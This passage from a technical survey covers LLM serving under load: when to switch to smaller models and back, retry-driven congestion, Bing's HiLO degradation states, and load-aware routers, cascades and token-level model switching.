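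The speed gain also disappeared in a later test. Heo and colleagues didn't include the time to send the converted cache to the other model's process. *CacheBridge* (Qu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the complete handoff from Qwen3 14B to 32B in SGLang, an open-source serving program. At 8,000 tokens, the linear mapping took 2.8 times as long as rereading. On 64 questions about long documents, it lowered the score from 58% to 35%.

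Their own version uses a smaller mapping, corrects it so that the receiving model's attention produces nearly the same results as after rereading, and sends the cache in blocks. It was faster than rereading above about 2,000 tokens, and about six times faster at 32,000. In handoffs from large to small, four of five model pairs scored between 81% and 114% of their rereading score on each of 11 tasks. These results come from the system's developers, and the speed tests covered only handoffs from small to large.

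Another drawback of CacheBridge is that it does the conversion on the GPUs of the model being replaced, which are already overloaded when high load triggers the switch.

### Where in a session to switch

The safest policy is to send only new conversations to the smaller model. This avoids rereading and handoff drift, and ordinary tests of the smaller model still apply because that model handles each conversation from the first message. But the larger model's load falls slowly, because it keeps the conversations it has already started. If conversations last 20 minutes on average and end at random, only about a fifth of those open at the start of a surge will have ended after five minutes, and half after 14. The smaller model also can't build on a larger model's earlier work. In the coding test, Haiku solved 54.6% of tasks alone and 65.6% when it continued work that Opus had started.

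Switching at task boundaries reduces load sooner when one session contains many short tasks. When the clerk opens the next claim, the smaller model can start with the new file and a few results from earlier work, so it has little to reread and no unfinished plan to follow. None of these studies tested this policy directly, but Ganz and colleagues' results suggest that the task has to be finished before the switch, since smaller models lost 5 to 6 points when the transcript was removed in the middle of a task. A pause in the conversation isn't enough if the user still has requirements to add.

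Switching at any turn gives the operator the most freedom, and some evidence supports it. Agarwal and colleagues found that, with caching included, favouring the current model cost 7.3% more than choosing a model at every turn, at similar accuracy. Choosing only at the first turn was 5.7 points less accurate. But their router chose models by the difficulty of each request, whereas a switch under load does not. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) also warns that frequent changes can make a service oscillate between models.

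The evidence supports switching under load at any turn mainly for short conversations and for work, such as coding, where tests can catch a bad result. It doesn't support switching just before a decision or an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment. An operator who needs to reduce load faster can pause some conversations between turns. This restored normal service within six minutes in every collapsed run where Huang and Liu tried it.

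Returning to the large model is a second handoff. Unless its old cache is still in memory, the large model has to process the whole context again, and it does this more slowly than the smaller one. In Heo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 32B took seven seconds to process 32,000 tokens, while Qwen3 14B took three. If every conversation returned to the large model as soon as the surge ended, the reprocessing could cause another surge.

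Switching back to the large model may also fail to repair the work. In the chat tests, a large model that took over before the final answer recovered most of the lost quality. In the coding tests, it recovered less than half when it continued from the smaller model's transcript. For Claude, discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus was more reliable than continuing, and cheaper. Restarting cost $0.90 per task, including the discarded steps, while continuing cost $1.61.

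If the smaller model has only been collecting facts, the conversation can therefore return to the large model before the user gives their last requirements. If the smaller model has already done a substantial part of the task, the large model should start again from the original request, or at least from the files without the transcript. In other cases, the switch back can wait until the next task, or until the user chooses it, as in Anthropic's applications.

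## Deciding when to switch and when to switch back

To decide when to switch, an operator needs a way to compare a worse answer with a late one. Switching too early gives people the smaller model's answers while the large model could still have served them, but if the operator waits too long, there is already a queue to clear.

### Effective accuracy

In *Model-Switching*, Zhang, Elnikety and colleagues (2020) argued that users of neural networks run as cloud services mainly care about effective accuracy, the share of requests that get a correct answer before the deadline. Their system switched to simpler models during load spikes, and under fluctuating load it had a higher effective accuracy than any single model.

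In the earlier insurance test, the large model was right 90% of the time and the smaller one 88%. If congestion makes 10% of the large model's answers late, its effective accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the smaller model does better as long as it is on time. Switching improves effective accuracy once more than about 2% of the large model's answers are late.

This measure treats a wrong answer as no worse than a late one, which is rarely true for an insurer. Suppose a correct answer on time is worth 1, a late answer 0, and a wrong answer on time −5. Each on-time answer from the large model is then worth 0.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.4 on average, and each answer from the smaller model 0.88 − 5 × 0.12 = 0.28. Switching now improves the average score only when more than 30% of the large model's answers are late. The operator has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than a late one before choosing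 a threshold.

### A router that learned when to switch

Jha, Hooper and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Best-Effort LLM Serving*, applied the idea to language models and let a router learn the policy by trial and error. They put three sizes of Meta's OPT model, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, on each of four GPUs. For every request, the router received the type of task, the number of requests each model was processing and an estimate of the arrival rate. Its reward was the chosen model's average accuracy on the task, relative to the largest model's, if that model met a deadline of 40 milliseconds per token, and zero otherwise.

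The largest model alone performed well up to about two requests a second, but missed many deadlines above that rate. The router kept the service usable at more than ten times that rate by sending more requests to the middle model and, at the highest rates, to the smallest. In a test with sudden bursts, the researchers averaged performance over every 20 consecutive requests. The router reached at least 96% of the best possible performance in 1,264 of these windows, compared with 307 for the largest model alone. But the largest model was perfect in all 307, whereas the router was perfect in only 142, so the router gave up some quality in good periods to avoid very bad ones.

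Switching also helped more than adding GPUs in this test. The router on four GPUs exceeded 90% of the best possible performance about 1.5 times as often as the largest model on eight.

These results come from small, old models of different sizes, with no distillation between them. The four tasks were multiple-choice tests, and the router was given each model's average accuracy on them in advance. The operator of a general assistant doesn't have these accuracy figures for most requests. A learned policy is also hard to inspect, because no fixed level of load determines which model answers. For decisions with serious consequences, an explicit threshold is easier to check.

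### Postponing work before switching

Some requests can wait, and postponing them lets the large model still answer them, which preserves quality. *NIYAMA* (Goel, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that does this. Serving requests in order of arrival delays everyone during a surge. Serving the earliest deadline first works well at low load, but when load slightly exceeds capacity, it can make nearly every request late.

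Suppose a server handles one request at a time. A long file is due in four seconds and needs six, and a short question is due in five seconds and needs one. If the server starts with the file, it finishes both late. If it starts with the question, only the file is late. Goel and colleagues' scheduler gives each request a score and serves the lowest first:

score = deadline + *α* × remaining processing time

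With *α* at zero, the scheduler runs the request with the earliest deadline first. A larger *α* favours short requests. The scheduler also moves requests that can't meet their deadlines to a separate queue and processes them when load falls. With load at 50% above capacity, it met the latency targets of more than 95% of requests. The postponed work still has to be done, so this method suits temporary bursts and services where some users can wait. An operator can postpone requests first and switch models only when the remaining urgent work exceeds capacity.

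### Load signals

A threshold rule switches models when a measure of load crosses a set level. Users notice latency, but it rises only after requests have begun to wait. GPU utilisation rises earlier, but once every GPU is busy, it stays the same whether demand exceeds capacity by 1% or 50%. Queue length shows how much unmet demand has built up, and the arrival rate shows how quickly it will grow.

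A signal that responds quickly is also noisy. In the tests with bursts, Jha and colleagues estimated the arrival rate from the last five arrivals. When arrivals are random, the average of five gaps between arrivals has a standard deviation of about 45% of the true average, so the estimated rate often jumps when the true rate hasn't changed. Averaging over a longer period reduces false alarms but delays the response. If demand exceeds capacity by two requests a second, a two-minute delay adds 240 requests to the queue.

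Different parts of a large service need different load signals. At Bing, Risvik and colleagues use queue length for network-bound services, processor use for ranking services and GPU use for models. Some services combine several measures.

### Separate levels for switching and switching back

Suppose a fleet has 100 slots, and a request takes 10 seconds on the large model and 6 seconds on the smaller one. The large model can then complete 10 requests a second. By Little's law, the average number of slots in use equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time per request, so at 9.5 arrivals a second the large model uses 95 slots and the smaller one uses 57.

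Suppose the operator uses the smaller model whenever more than 90 slots are busy, and the large model otherwise. If steady demand would fill 95 slots with the large model but only 57 with the smaller one, the service will keep alternating between them. The large model pushes the number of busy slots above 90, the smaller model brings it back down, and the cycle repeats. In a chat service, each switch also hands conversations from one model to the other, which has to reprocess them.

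The remedy is to use a lower level for switching back, so that the service returns to the large model only when that model can handle the load. The two levels should satisfy

exit level ≤ entry level × (smaller model's time per task / large model's time per task)

Here the exit level should be at most 90 × 6/10 = 54 slots, because 54 busy slots on the smaller model mean nine arrivals a second, which would fill 90 slots on the larger one. A somewhat lower exit level leaves room for random variation. BrownoutServe's controller has a similar gap, between 80% and 100% of its latency target.

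The load level that triggers the switch also depends on which requests the operator moves. If only new conversations go to the smaller model, the large model's load falls slowly, so the switch has to start earlier.

### How retries use up the extra capacity

So far, each task has taken one request. Sanabria adds users who ask again after a bad answer. Let *d* be the probability that an answer fails the user, and *ρ* the probability that a dissatisfied user retries. Each attempt leads to another with probability *dρ*, so the expected number of attempts is

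1 + *dρ* + (*dρ*)² + … = 1/(1 − *dρ*)

Multiplying this by the time per attempt gives the capacity one task uses.

In Sanabria's example from the first section, *d* is 0.6 and *ρ* is 0.8, so a task takes the smaller model 1/0.52 = 1.92 attempts. At 60 milliseconds per attempt, that is 115 milliseconds, 15% more than the large model, which takes 100 and never fails. The smaller model draws 2 kilowatts and the large model draws 4, so the smaller one uses 231 joules per task instead of 400, a saving of 42%. With these figures, switching to the smaller model saves energy but reduces capacity whenever *dρ* is between 0.4 and 0.7, so an operator who watched only the energy bill would think the switch was working while the queue grew.

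In the fleet of 100 slots, suppose a surge brings 12 new tasks a second and 80% of dissatisfied users retry:

| Model | Answers that fail | Slot time per task | Tasks cleared per second | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0% | 10 s | 10 | Grows by 2 a second |
| Smaller | 20% | 7.1 s | 14 | Shrinks by 2 a second |
| Smaller | 40% | 8.8 s | 11.3 | Grows by 0.7 a second |
| Smaller | 60% | 11.5 s | 8.7 | Grows by 3.3 a second |

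After five minutes with the large model, 600 tasks are waiting. If the operator then switches to the smaller model, the queue clears in another five minutes when 20% of answers fail, but grows to 1,600 tasks in that time when 60% fail. Tasks whose users gave up count as cleared, and they make up 5% of tasks at the lower failure rate and 23% at the higher one.

Once a queue has formed, it drains only if new tasks arrive more slowly than the model clears them:

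arrivals per second < slots × (1 − *dρ*) / time per attempt

With 12 arrivals a second, the smaller model must therefore fail less than 35% of the time for the queue to stop growing. Between 35% and 50%, the switch only slows the queue's growth. Above 50%, the queue grows faster than it would with the large model.

Switching to the smaller model looks better when the large model also fails sometimes. If 10% of the large model's answers fail, it completes 9.2 tasks a second instead of 10, and the smaller model's break-even failure rate rises from 50% to 56%.

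### A switch that outlasts the surge

Retries can also keep a service on the smaller model after demand has fallen. Suppose new tasks drop to eight a second. Without retries, the smaller model would use 48 slots, below the exit level of 54, and the service would return to the large model. But if 20% of answers fail, each task takes 7.1 seconds and the smaller model settles at 57 slots, so the service never switches back, even though the large model would need only 80 slots.

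Sanabria proves that, in general, a service can return to the large model only if the rate of new tasks, multiplied by the smaller model's time per task including retries, is below the exit level. The operator can meet this condition here by including retries when setting the exit level, which allows up to 90 × 7.1/10 = 64 slots. Any exit level between 57 and 64 slots then lets the service return to the large model and stay there.

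At a 60% failure rate, load on the smaller model would settle at 92 slots. This is above the entry level of 90, so no exit level below the entry level would trigger a return. The operator could instead base the return on the rate of new tasks, since eight a second at 10 seconds each would clearly fit on the large model.

Server logs don't show the rate of new tasks directly, because they record a retry as a new request. With eight new tasks a second, the log would show 9.5 requests a second at a 20% failure rate and 15.4 at 60%. Someone who read 15.4 as new demand would conclude that the large model couldn't handle it. Multiplying the logged rate by 1 − *dρ* gives the rate of new tasks.

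### Switching before the surge

When the smaller model does add capacity, switching sooner keeps the queue shorter. In the fleet above, with a 20% failure rate, each minute of delay adds 120 tasks to the queue, which take another minute to clear. An insurer that knows a storm is coming could switch before the claims arrive, but if the storm misses, customers will have received the smaller model's answers unnecessarily.

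Sanabria argues for switching some tasks early even when the smaller model fails so often that moving all of them would make congestion worse. In his example, a system with 3,000 slots faces a surge of 33,300 very short tasks a second. The large model can clear 30,000 a second, but moving all the tasks to the smaller model reduces this to 26,000, regardless of when the operator switches. If 30% of the traffic consists of tasks that the smaller model rarely fails, and the operator moves only those before the surge, the two models together need 2,940 slots and no queue forms.

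Sanabria proves that, under certain conditions, this policy costs less than waiting for the fleet to fill up and then moving everyone. The conditions include that the surge lasts long enough and would overload the fleet even with everyone on the smaller model. The two policies also move different tasks, so the proof doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from acting early.

The result also depends on how much a lost customer costs. For a two-second surge, Sanabria calculates that waiting costs at least $21,386 and acting early costs at most $8,650. Delays account for only $10 of the first figure. The rest of it, and nearly all of the second figure, is the assumed loss from dissatisfied users who give up, so the comparison depends mostly on Sanabria's assumptions about those users.

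### Assumptions and simulation checks

In Sanabria's model, users who are dissatisfied with an answer retry immediately, and every attempt at a task has the same chance of failing. Nobody resends a request or leaves because of the wait. Leaving out these reactions to waiting probably makes the large model look better than it would be in a real queue. On the other hand, switching has no overhead in Sanabria's model, whereas a real service may have to reprocess conversations.

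The smaller model's throughput depends heavily on whether repeated attempts fail independently. A smaller model that can't do a task is likely to fail again when the user repeats it. Suppose it always fails 20% of tasks and never fails the others. With *ρ* = 0.8, a task it can't do takes five attempts on average, so the average over all tasks is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. In the fleet of 100 slots, the smaller model would then clear 9.3 tasks a second, compared with 10 for the large model and 14 for the smaller model when each attempt had an independent 20% chance of failing. Operators should therefore measure how many attempts tasks take, as well as how often first answers fail.

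Sanabria's formulas also treat requests as a steady flow, so he checked them by simulating individual requests. For a fleet of 3,000 slots, the formulas put the tipping point at a failure rate of 41.75% and predict that the queue would pass a chosen size within 30 seconds at rates above 42.17%. In 200 simulations at each rate, the queue passed that size in none at 41.75%, in 58.5% at 42.2% and in all at 42.5%. Randomness therefore moves the tipping point very little in a large fleet, though the change was more gradual with only 750 slots. The simulations use the same assumptions about users as the formulas, so they don't show how often real people retry.

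He then simulated a day of demand for five services. He took the models' speed and quality from public benchmarks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Kimi models, but chose the demand, retry rates and customer values himself, so the results don't describe how those companies' services perform. The limit was that at most 5% of attempts in any hour could take longer than 300 seconds. A rule that switched everyone when a threshold was reached, with the threshold levels tuned for each service, exceeded this limit in four of the five services, for between 2 and 23 hours of the day.

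A policy calculated from forecast demand stayed within the limit in every hour. It also had the advantage of being able to choose different models for different customers. In the Kimi case, the best policy was never to switch, because retries cancelled the gain from every smaller model. When Sanabria added random errors with a standard deviation of 10% or 25% to the forecasts, the calculated policy still stayed within the limit in 18 of 20 runs for the Anthropic case and all 20 for the Google case.

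The formulas are less reliable for setting exact levels. Under the calculated policy, their hourly queue estimates differed from the simulation by 12% on average and by 42.5% in the worst hour, which occurred during a surge.

To use the model, an operator mainly needs the product *dρ*, the share of answers that lead to a retry. The operator can estimate it from logs by counting how often users repeat a question within minutes. Comparing the large model in quiet hours with the smaller one in busy hours would be misleading, because the busy-hour users may be different people and less patient. Sanabria suggests using switches that had nothing to do with the users, such as those on a fixed daily schedule.

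### How Bing reduces service under load

Risvik and colleagues describe HiLO (High Load Optimizer), a Microsoft system that has run in the Bing search engine since 2025. It followed the incident described in the first section, in which programs kept calling an overloaded model service. Relevance in the affected datacentre fell by 1.11 points, and fell again whenever load rose over the next two days, until engineers reduced the extra calls. Each service had followed its own overload rules, with no coordination between them.

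HiLO coordinates them through service states, which are predefined operating modes that set how much each participating service cuts back. Web search has six, from L0 (full service) to L5. Each service reports a load factor, a number that rises with the risk of overload and uses the same scale across services. Every two minutes, HiLO combines samples of these reports and selects one state for each product, such as web or image search. It can then reduce the requests a calling program sends and the work the model service does at the same time.

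When load rises, HiLO moves to more restrictive states, and a damping setting slows its return to less restrictive ones. Each service also keeps its own limits and applies either HiLO's level or its own, whichever is stricter. This gives some protection between HiLO's decisions and if HiLO fails.

The engineers choose the combinations in advance and test them before use, which can take weeks or months of work across teams. These are the states for one large ranking model, which scores documents for a search:

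| State | Calls to the model | Time per call | Loss of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | −3% | No change | Below 0.1 points |
| L2 | −7% | No change | Below 0.1 points |
| L3 | −13% | No change | Below 0.1 points |
| L4 | −22% | −7% | 0.1 to 0.25 points |
| L5 | −29% | −12% | 0.1 to 0.25 points |

The system makes fewer calls by running fewer variants of each query and scoring fewer documents. Each call takes less time in L4 and L5 because layer reduction runs the model with fewer layers. Of these measures, layer reduction is the closest to switching to a smaller model. Risvik and colleagues had validated it for this ranking model but not yet put it into production, so HiLO's production results don't show how well it works under real surges. Skipping the ranking model altogether would lower relevance by far more than 0.5 points.

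### Relevance and recovery at Bing

In January 2026, HiLO handled nine traffic surges, which lasted from about 10 minutes to three hours and reached 1.02 to 2.38 times the normal peak. The largest loss of relevance was 0.425 points, below the limit of 0.5, and came during the largest surge. In every surge, Bing ran in a reduced state for less time than traffic stayed above its normal peak.

The losses were much smaller than in the incident that led to HiLO, but the events differed in size and cause. Risvik and colleagues also compared capacity tests with and without HiLO in two datacentres, at about twice the normal peak. There was no loss of relevance with HiLO, compared with falls of 0.05 and 0.02 points without it, and fewer searches failed to return results. These tests raised traffic slowly, which may explain why the older system performed fairly well.

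Damping didn't prevent every oscillation. When one datacentre closed for more than 30 hours of maintenance, another received extra traffic and didn't have enough capacity for a GPU-intensive model. HiLO switched back and forth between states for hours, until engineers added capacity. Bing accepts this because staying in a reduced state for too long loses more revenue than trying to recover too soon. Relevance fell by at most 0.38 points, and the consistency of results recovered as soon as the load fell. A chatbot operator might choose stronger damping, because each switch can cause handoffs between models.

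A system that handles overload well can hide a lasting shortage. In one case, several datacentres went into reduced states every day for more than two weeks because there was too little model capacity. Relevance and error rates stayed within their limits, so the problem looked less serious than it was. The engineers now track how often the service is reduced, by how much and for how long.

### Search relevance and chatbot judgement

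Bing's relevance score gives the most weight to useful results near the top of the page. A user who gets a slightly worse list can still pick another result. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and a relevance score doesn't measure whether the chatbot refuses harmful requests, admits uncertainty or treats two claimants alike. The 0.5-point limit therefore can't be applied to a chatbot.

Even in search, the score does not capture some changes that users may notice. Relevance barely fell for the ranking model in L1, but in experiments with Bing users, a measure of fresh content dropped by about 11% in L1 and by 14% to 15% in L2. On mobile devices in L1, people reworded their searches 3.5% more often than under full service, a mild version of the retries in Sanabria's model. The increases on desktop and in L2 were not statistically significant. At about twice the normal load, repeated searches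 also returned identical results less often, while relevance held steady.

Microsoft also uses HiLO for Copilot Search, Bing's conversational search product, but there it reduces the number of requests instead of the quality of the answers. As load rises, HiLO moves the Copilot tab to a less prominent place, then turns off extra suggestions and other features that call the models. In the most restrictive state, it hides the tab.

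## Choosing which requests go to the smaller model

An operator who needs to reduce load on the large model can move all requests to the smaller one, or only some. Moving only some keeps the large model for the requests that benefit most from it, but this requires a router that predicts the benefit before either model has answered.

### The routing rule

Patel, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Delay*, send each request to the model with the highest score:

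score = predicted quality − *λ* × cost − *δ* × predicted delay

Quality ranges from 0 to 1. The operator chooses *λ* and *δ* based on how much quality they would give up to save money or time.

Suppose an insurer measures cost in cents and delay in seconds, and sets both weights to 0.01. It would give up one percentage point of quality to save either one cent or one second. A request costs 2 cents on the large model and 1 cent on the smaller one. In a surge, the large model's delay rises from 2 seconds to 12, and the smaller model's from 1 second to 2. The easy request is for the excess on a policy, and the hard one is about whether an exclusion applies to a disputed storm claim.

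| Request | Load | Large model | Smaller model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | 0.98 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.94 | 0.95 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.93 | Large |
| Easy | High | 0.98 − 0.02 − 0.12 = 0.84 | 0.95 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.92 | Smaller |
| Hard | Low | 0.85 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.81 | 0.60 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.58 | Large |
| Hard | High | 0.85 − 0.02 − 0.12 = 0.71 | 0.60 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.57 | Large |

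The rule needs no separate threshold for switching, because the delay already reflects the load. If the smaller model's delay stays at 2 seconds, the easy request goes to the smaller model once the large model's delay exceeds 4 seconds, and the hard request does so only once the large model's delay exceeds 26 seconds.

Patel and colleagues mainly use a version with a delay limit. Among the models that are expected to meet the limit, the router picks the one with the highest quality minus cost. If none are expected to meet it, the router picks the fastest. With a limit of 10 seconds, the hard request in the example would go to the smaller model during the surge, losing 25 points of quality to save 10 seconds. A limit therefore makes sense only where a late answer is nearly worthless.

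### Predicting quality and delay

To predict answer quality in *RouteBalance*, Da and Kalyvianaki (2026) had each of their models answer about 15,000 prompts and used another language model to grade the answers. For a new request, their router finds the 50 most similar prompts and averages each model's grades on them, giving closer matches more weight. It predicts the length of each model's answer in the same way.

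When the researchers replaced these predictions with each model's overall average, requests took 2.2 to 15.8 times as long, because the router could no longer identify which requests a smaller model could handle. Using only a quarter of the graded prompts slowed requests by at most 18%. The grades came from Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller than the largest model it graded, and any errors in its grades carry over into the router's predictions.

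Da and Kalyvianaki predict the delay on each server from

delay = *P* + *τ*(*L* + *D*/*n*)

Here *P* is the time to process the prompt, *τ* the time to write one token and *L* the predicted length of the answer. *D* is the number of tokens the server still has to write for other requests, and *n* is the number of requests it is running. The *D*/*n* term applies only when the server is full or has a queue.

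On one set of servers running a 72-billion-parameter model, a 1,000-token prompt takes about 0.2 seconds to process and each token of the answer takes 44 milliseconds, so a 100-token answer takes 4.6 seconds in total. If the server has a queue and 50 running requests, with 5,000 tokens still to write, the predicted total rises to 9.1 seconds.

Servers' load reports are always slightly out of date. If ten requests arrive between two reports, a router that relies on the last one may send all ten to the same idle server. Da and Kalyvianaki's router avoids this by keeping its own running count, which it updates each time it assigns a request.

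Simpler estimates of the time to first token can be badly wrong. Patel and colleagues first divided the number of prompt tokens waiting at a server by the server's usual processing speed. For a small Qwen model, this estimate was off by 85% on average because it ignored the work of generating answers to other requests. They then took a snapshot of every request on the server and simulated the server's next batches up to the new request's first token. This reduced the average error to about 5%, and each prediction took a tenth of a millisecond. The router did about as well with either estimate at low arrival rates, but the simulation's advantage grew as load rose. Snapshots up to 0.4 seconds old worked nearly as well as fresh ones.

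A router that can't see the requests on a server can still estimate the average wait. If a server can run *k* requests at once and completes *μ* a second, and *α* arrive every second, Patel and colleagues' formula is

average wait = (*α*/*μ*)*ᵏ* / (*μ* − *α*)

With *k* = 25 and *μ* = 10, the average wait is 0.07 seconds at 9 arrivals a second and 7.8 seconds at 9.9. The formula assumes random arrivals and highly variable answer lengths. It matched the delays the researchers measured on one GPU, but it gives only an average, so the router can't use it to detect a burst that has just begun.

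### Routers that ignore queues

Many routers treat a model's speed as fixed. *HW-Router* (Kabir, Xue et al., 2026) tested two of these, CARROT and IRT-Router, with five open models on two GPUs. CARROT sent most requests to the same 3-billion-parameter model at every arrival rate. That model's queue grew while the others had almost none, and it eventually became slower than an idle 14-billion-parameter model. The smaller model can become a bottleneck in the same way when a system switches to it under load.

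Kabir and colleagues' router reads queue lengths, memory use and recent speeds several times a second. They compared it with two other routers, CARROT and IRT-Router, at 15 to 21 requests a second, more than the servers could handle. At the same quality, its average delay was about 16 seconds, compared with 40 for the other two. At a modest quality level, it met the latency target for 97% of requests, compared with 51% for CARROT and 65% for IRT-Router.

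Under CARROT, the two GPUs' queues differed by 13 requests, which the paper wrongly describes as one GPU having 13 times as much work as the other. The average was 6.5 requests per GPU, so one GPU had about 13 requests and the other almost none. Both comparison routers ignore queues, so the results show that measuring load helps, but a simpler method that also measured it might have done nearly as well.

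Choosing a model by queue length alone causes a different problem. In tests, Patel and colleagues met most delay targets by sending each request to the server with the fewest requests, but this approach relied heavily on the smallest model to do so.

### Choosing the model and the server together

Usually a router picks the model, and a separate load balancer then picks one of the servers running it. If all the large model's servers are busy, the load balancer can't send the request to another model. Da and Kalyvianaki's system, RouteBalance, chooses the model and the server together. It collects requests for a fraction of a second, scores every server for each request, and updates its load estimates after each assignment.

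They tested it on 28 GPUs running 13 servers: two for Qwen2.5 72B, three for the 14-billion-parameter version, five for the 7-billion and three for the 3-billion. These are different sizes from the same model family, so the results are not evidence about distillation. The test used 3,532 prompts from seven public datasets, including chat, code, maths and harmful requests, sent at average rates of 12 to 42 a second.

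The comparison included two routers that ignore load. AvengersPro groups similar prompts and picks the model with the best balance of accuracy and cost for each group. BEST-Route picks the cheapest model that is likely enough to match the strongest one. The researchers ran both routers at several settings, each with four methods of choosing a server. They also tested five such methods without a router. That gave 41 configurations at each of six arrival rates, or 246 in total.

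RouteBalance ran with eight sets of weights. A competing setting counted as beaten if at least one of the eight was no worse on quality, average delay and cost, and better on at least one of them. RouteBalance beat 231 of the 246. The reductions below are medians at equal quality:

| Requests per second | Settings beaten | Reduction in average delay | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 37 of 41 | 23% | 26% |
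| 18 | 37 of 41 | 27% | 31% |
| 24 | 36 of 41 | 31% | 32% |
| 30 | 39 of 41 | 37% | 32% |
| 36 | 41 of 41 | 47% | 37% |
| 42 | 41 of 41 | 60% | 33% |

One setting of AvengersPro shows why the gap in delay grows. It sent 55% of requests to the 72-billion-parameter model at every arrival rate, and its average delay rose from 5.9 to 14.3 seconds as the rate increased. With its default weights, RouteBalance stayed between 4.6 and 4.9 seconds, with quality at least as high. Most of the settings that RouteBalance failed to beat were versions of BEST-Route, at the lower arrival rates, that sent at least 90% of requests to the two smallest models.

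RouteBalance's default weights are 80% for quality and 10% each for delay and cost. As load rose from 12 to 42 requests a second, the share of requests it sent to the 72-billion-parameter model fell from 39% to 32%, partly because it divides each model's quality advantage by the range of predicted quality among all requests collected in the same round. Busy rounds contain more requests and a wider range, so the same advantage counts for less. When the researchers scaled quality separately for each request, the share stayed at 48% at every rate, and delay at the highest rate was up to 55% longer.

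This scaling has a drawback for serious decisions, because whether a claim goes to the large model can depend on which other requests arrived in the same fraction of a second. An auditor who has only the claim could not reproduce the choice.

The router also needs enough capacity to keep up with incoming requests. At 36 requests a second, one setting of BEST-Route took 2.2 seconds to choose a model, compared with 0.2 seconds for RouteBalance, which handles requests in batches. When RouteBalance handled requests one at a time, they waited up to 59 seconds for a decision at the highest request rate.

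RouteBalance kept its advantage in further tests. With bursty arrivals, its average delay stayed between 4.4 and 5.0 seconds, against 5.8 to 14.4 seconds for AvengersPro. On models from Google's Gemma 3 family, no competing setting beat it. All of these results come from the system's developers, and the count of 231 looks more impressive than it would with a single choice of weights, because RouteBalance had eight chances to beat each competitor.

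Patel and colleagues report that their router scored 63% higher on average than RouteBalance and another load-aware router. The score was quality minus cost, with no credit for answers whose first token came late. But they used their own version of RouteBalance, which estimates the time to finish an answer, and judged it on the time to start one. They also ran only one server per model, so the test left out one of the two choices RouteBalance makes. The test therefore doesn't settle which router is better.

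### A price for scarce capacity

*RouterWise* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty from each model's predicted quality on a request, then sends the request to the model with the highest result. A model's penalty rises when it is assigned more requests than it can serve and falls when it is assigned too few.

Suppose five requests would gain 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.25 in quality from the large model, and the operator sends it only the requests whose gain exceeds a threshold. If the large model has room for four, any threshold between 0.03 and 0.05 selects the right ones. If a surge leaves room for only two, the threshold has to rise to between 0.10 and 0.18. Room for a third request would then add 0.10 to total quality, so the threshold also indicates roughly what more capacity would be worth. Sanabria calculates a similar value in money, for each hour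 and group of customers, and calls it the shadow price of intelligence.

A price is easier to inspect than a score that changes with every queue. An operator could calculate a price for each service state in advance and apply the same threshold to everyone while that state lasted. However, Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues assume a constant arrival rate and a known mix of prompts, so the price would be wrong if a storm changed both.

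They also found that how GPUs are divided among the models can matter as much as the router. With the same hardware and latency target, the best achievable quality score ranged from 0.30 to 0.56, depending on how much computing power each model received.

### Cascades and their extra delay

A cascade lets the smaller model answer first and passes doubtful cases to the large model. This decision is based on an actual answer instead of a prediction, which also makes it possible to set limits on errors, as the next section explains. The disadvantage is that hard requests use both models.

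In the fleet of 100 slots from the previous section, a request takes 6 seconds on the smaller model and 10 on the large one. If the cascade passes 30% of requests on to the large model, the average is 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 9 seconds, and the fleet completes 11.1 requests a second instead of 10. A router that sent the same 30% straight to the large model would average 7.2 seconds, and the fleet would complete 13.9 requests a second. The cascade reduces capacity once it passes on more than 40%. Users with hard requests also wait at least 16 seconds, and the service can't start showing them an answer until it has checked the smaller model's answer.

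Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues compared their system with a cascade called FrugalGPT and a router called RouteLLM. All three used the same three open models, of unrelated origin, on four GPUs, and the researchers tuned them to give about the same quality. These are the average times to first token:

| Requests per second | RouterWise | RouteLLM (router) | FrugalGPT (cascade) |
|---|---|---|---|
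| 50 | 0.86 s | 0.82 s | 1.5 s |
| 60 | 0.55 s | 1.1 s | 2.7 s |
| 70 | 0.57 s | 2.5 s | 12.3 s |
| 80 | 0.60 s | 7.8 s | 24.2 s |

The cascade sent every request to the cheapest model first, and that model's queue filled almost immediately. But the researchers attribute most of the gap to RouterWise's ability to choose how to divide the GPUs, while the other two systems ran each model on its own fixed GPUs. A cascade that gave its first model more computing power could do much better. RouterWise also exceeded its latency targets by up to 0.1 seconds, and the quality of all three systems fell from about 0.59 to 0.51 as load rose.

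### Switching models within an answer

*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) switches between models token by token. It uses two models, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1, so its evidence is about switching between two students of the same teacher.

The small model solved 12% of AIME problems, and the larger one solved 57%. Fu and colleagues report that the two gave different answers to 45% of the problems, which is exactly the difference between their scores. The disagreement rate would be this low only if the small model never solved a problem that the larger one missed, and if both gave the same wrong answer whenever both failed. The true rate is therefore probably higher.

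Yet when given the larger model's solutions to a mix of maths, programming and science questions, the small model would have chosen a different next token at only 11% of positions. To find out which differences mattered, the researchers had the larger model finish the sentence from each of the two tokens and a third model compare the results. The meaning changed at about 5% of positions. So a few different tokens early in a solution can lead to a different answer, even when the models agree on most tokens.

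Fu and colleagues trained a small network to predict these tokens from the small model's output, partly from how uncertain it was. The small model writes the answer, and the larger one replaces any token that the network flags. These are average scores on maths, programming and science tests, with the average time for an AIME problem:

| System | Average score | Time per AIME problem |
|---|---|---|
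| 1.5B alone | 10% | 199 s |
| 14B alone (also distilled from R1) | 43% | 328 s |
| 32B alone | 50% | 498 s |
| 1.5B with 32B for flagged tokens | 46% | 218 s |

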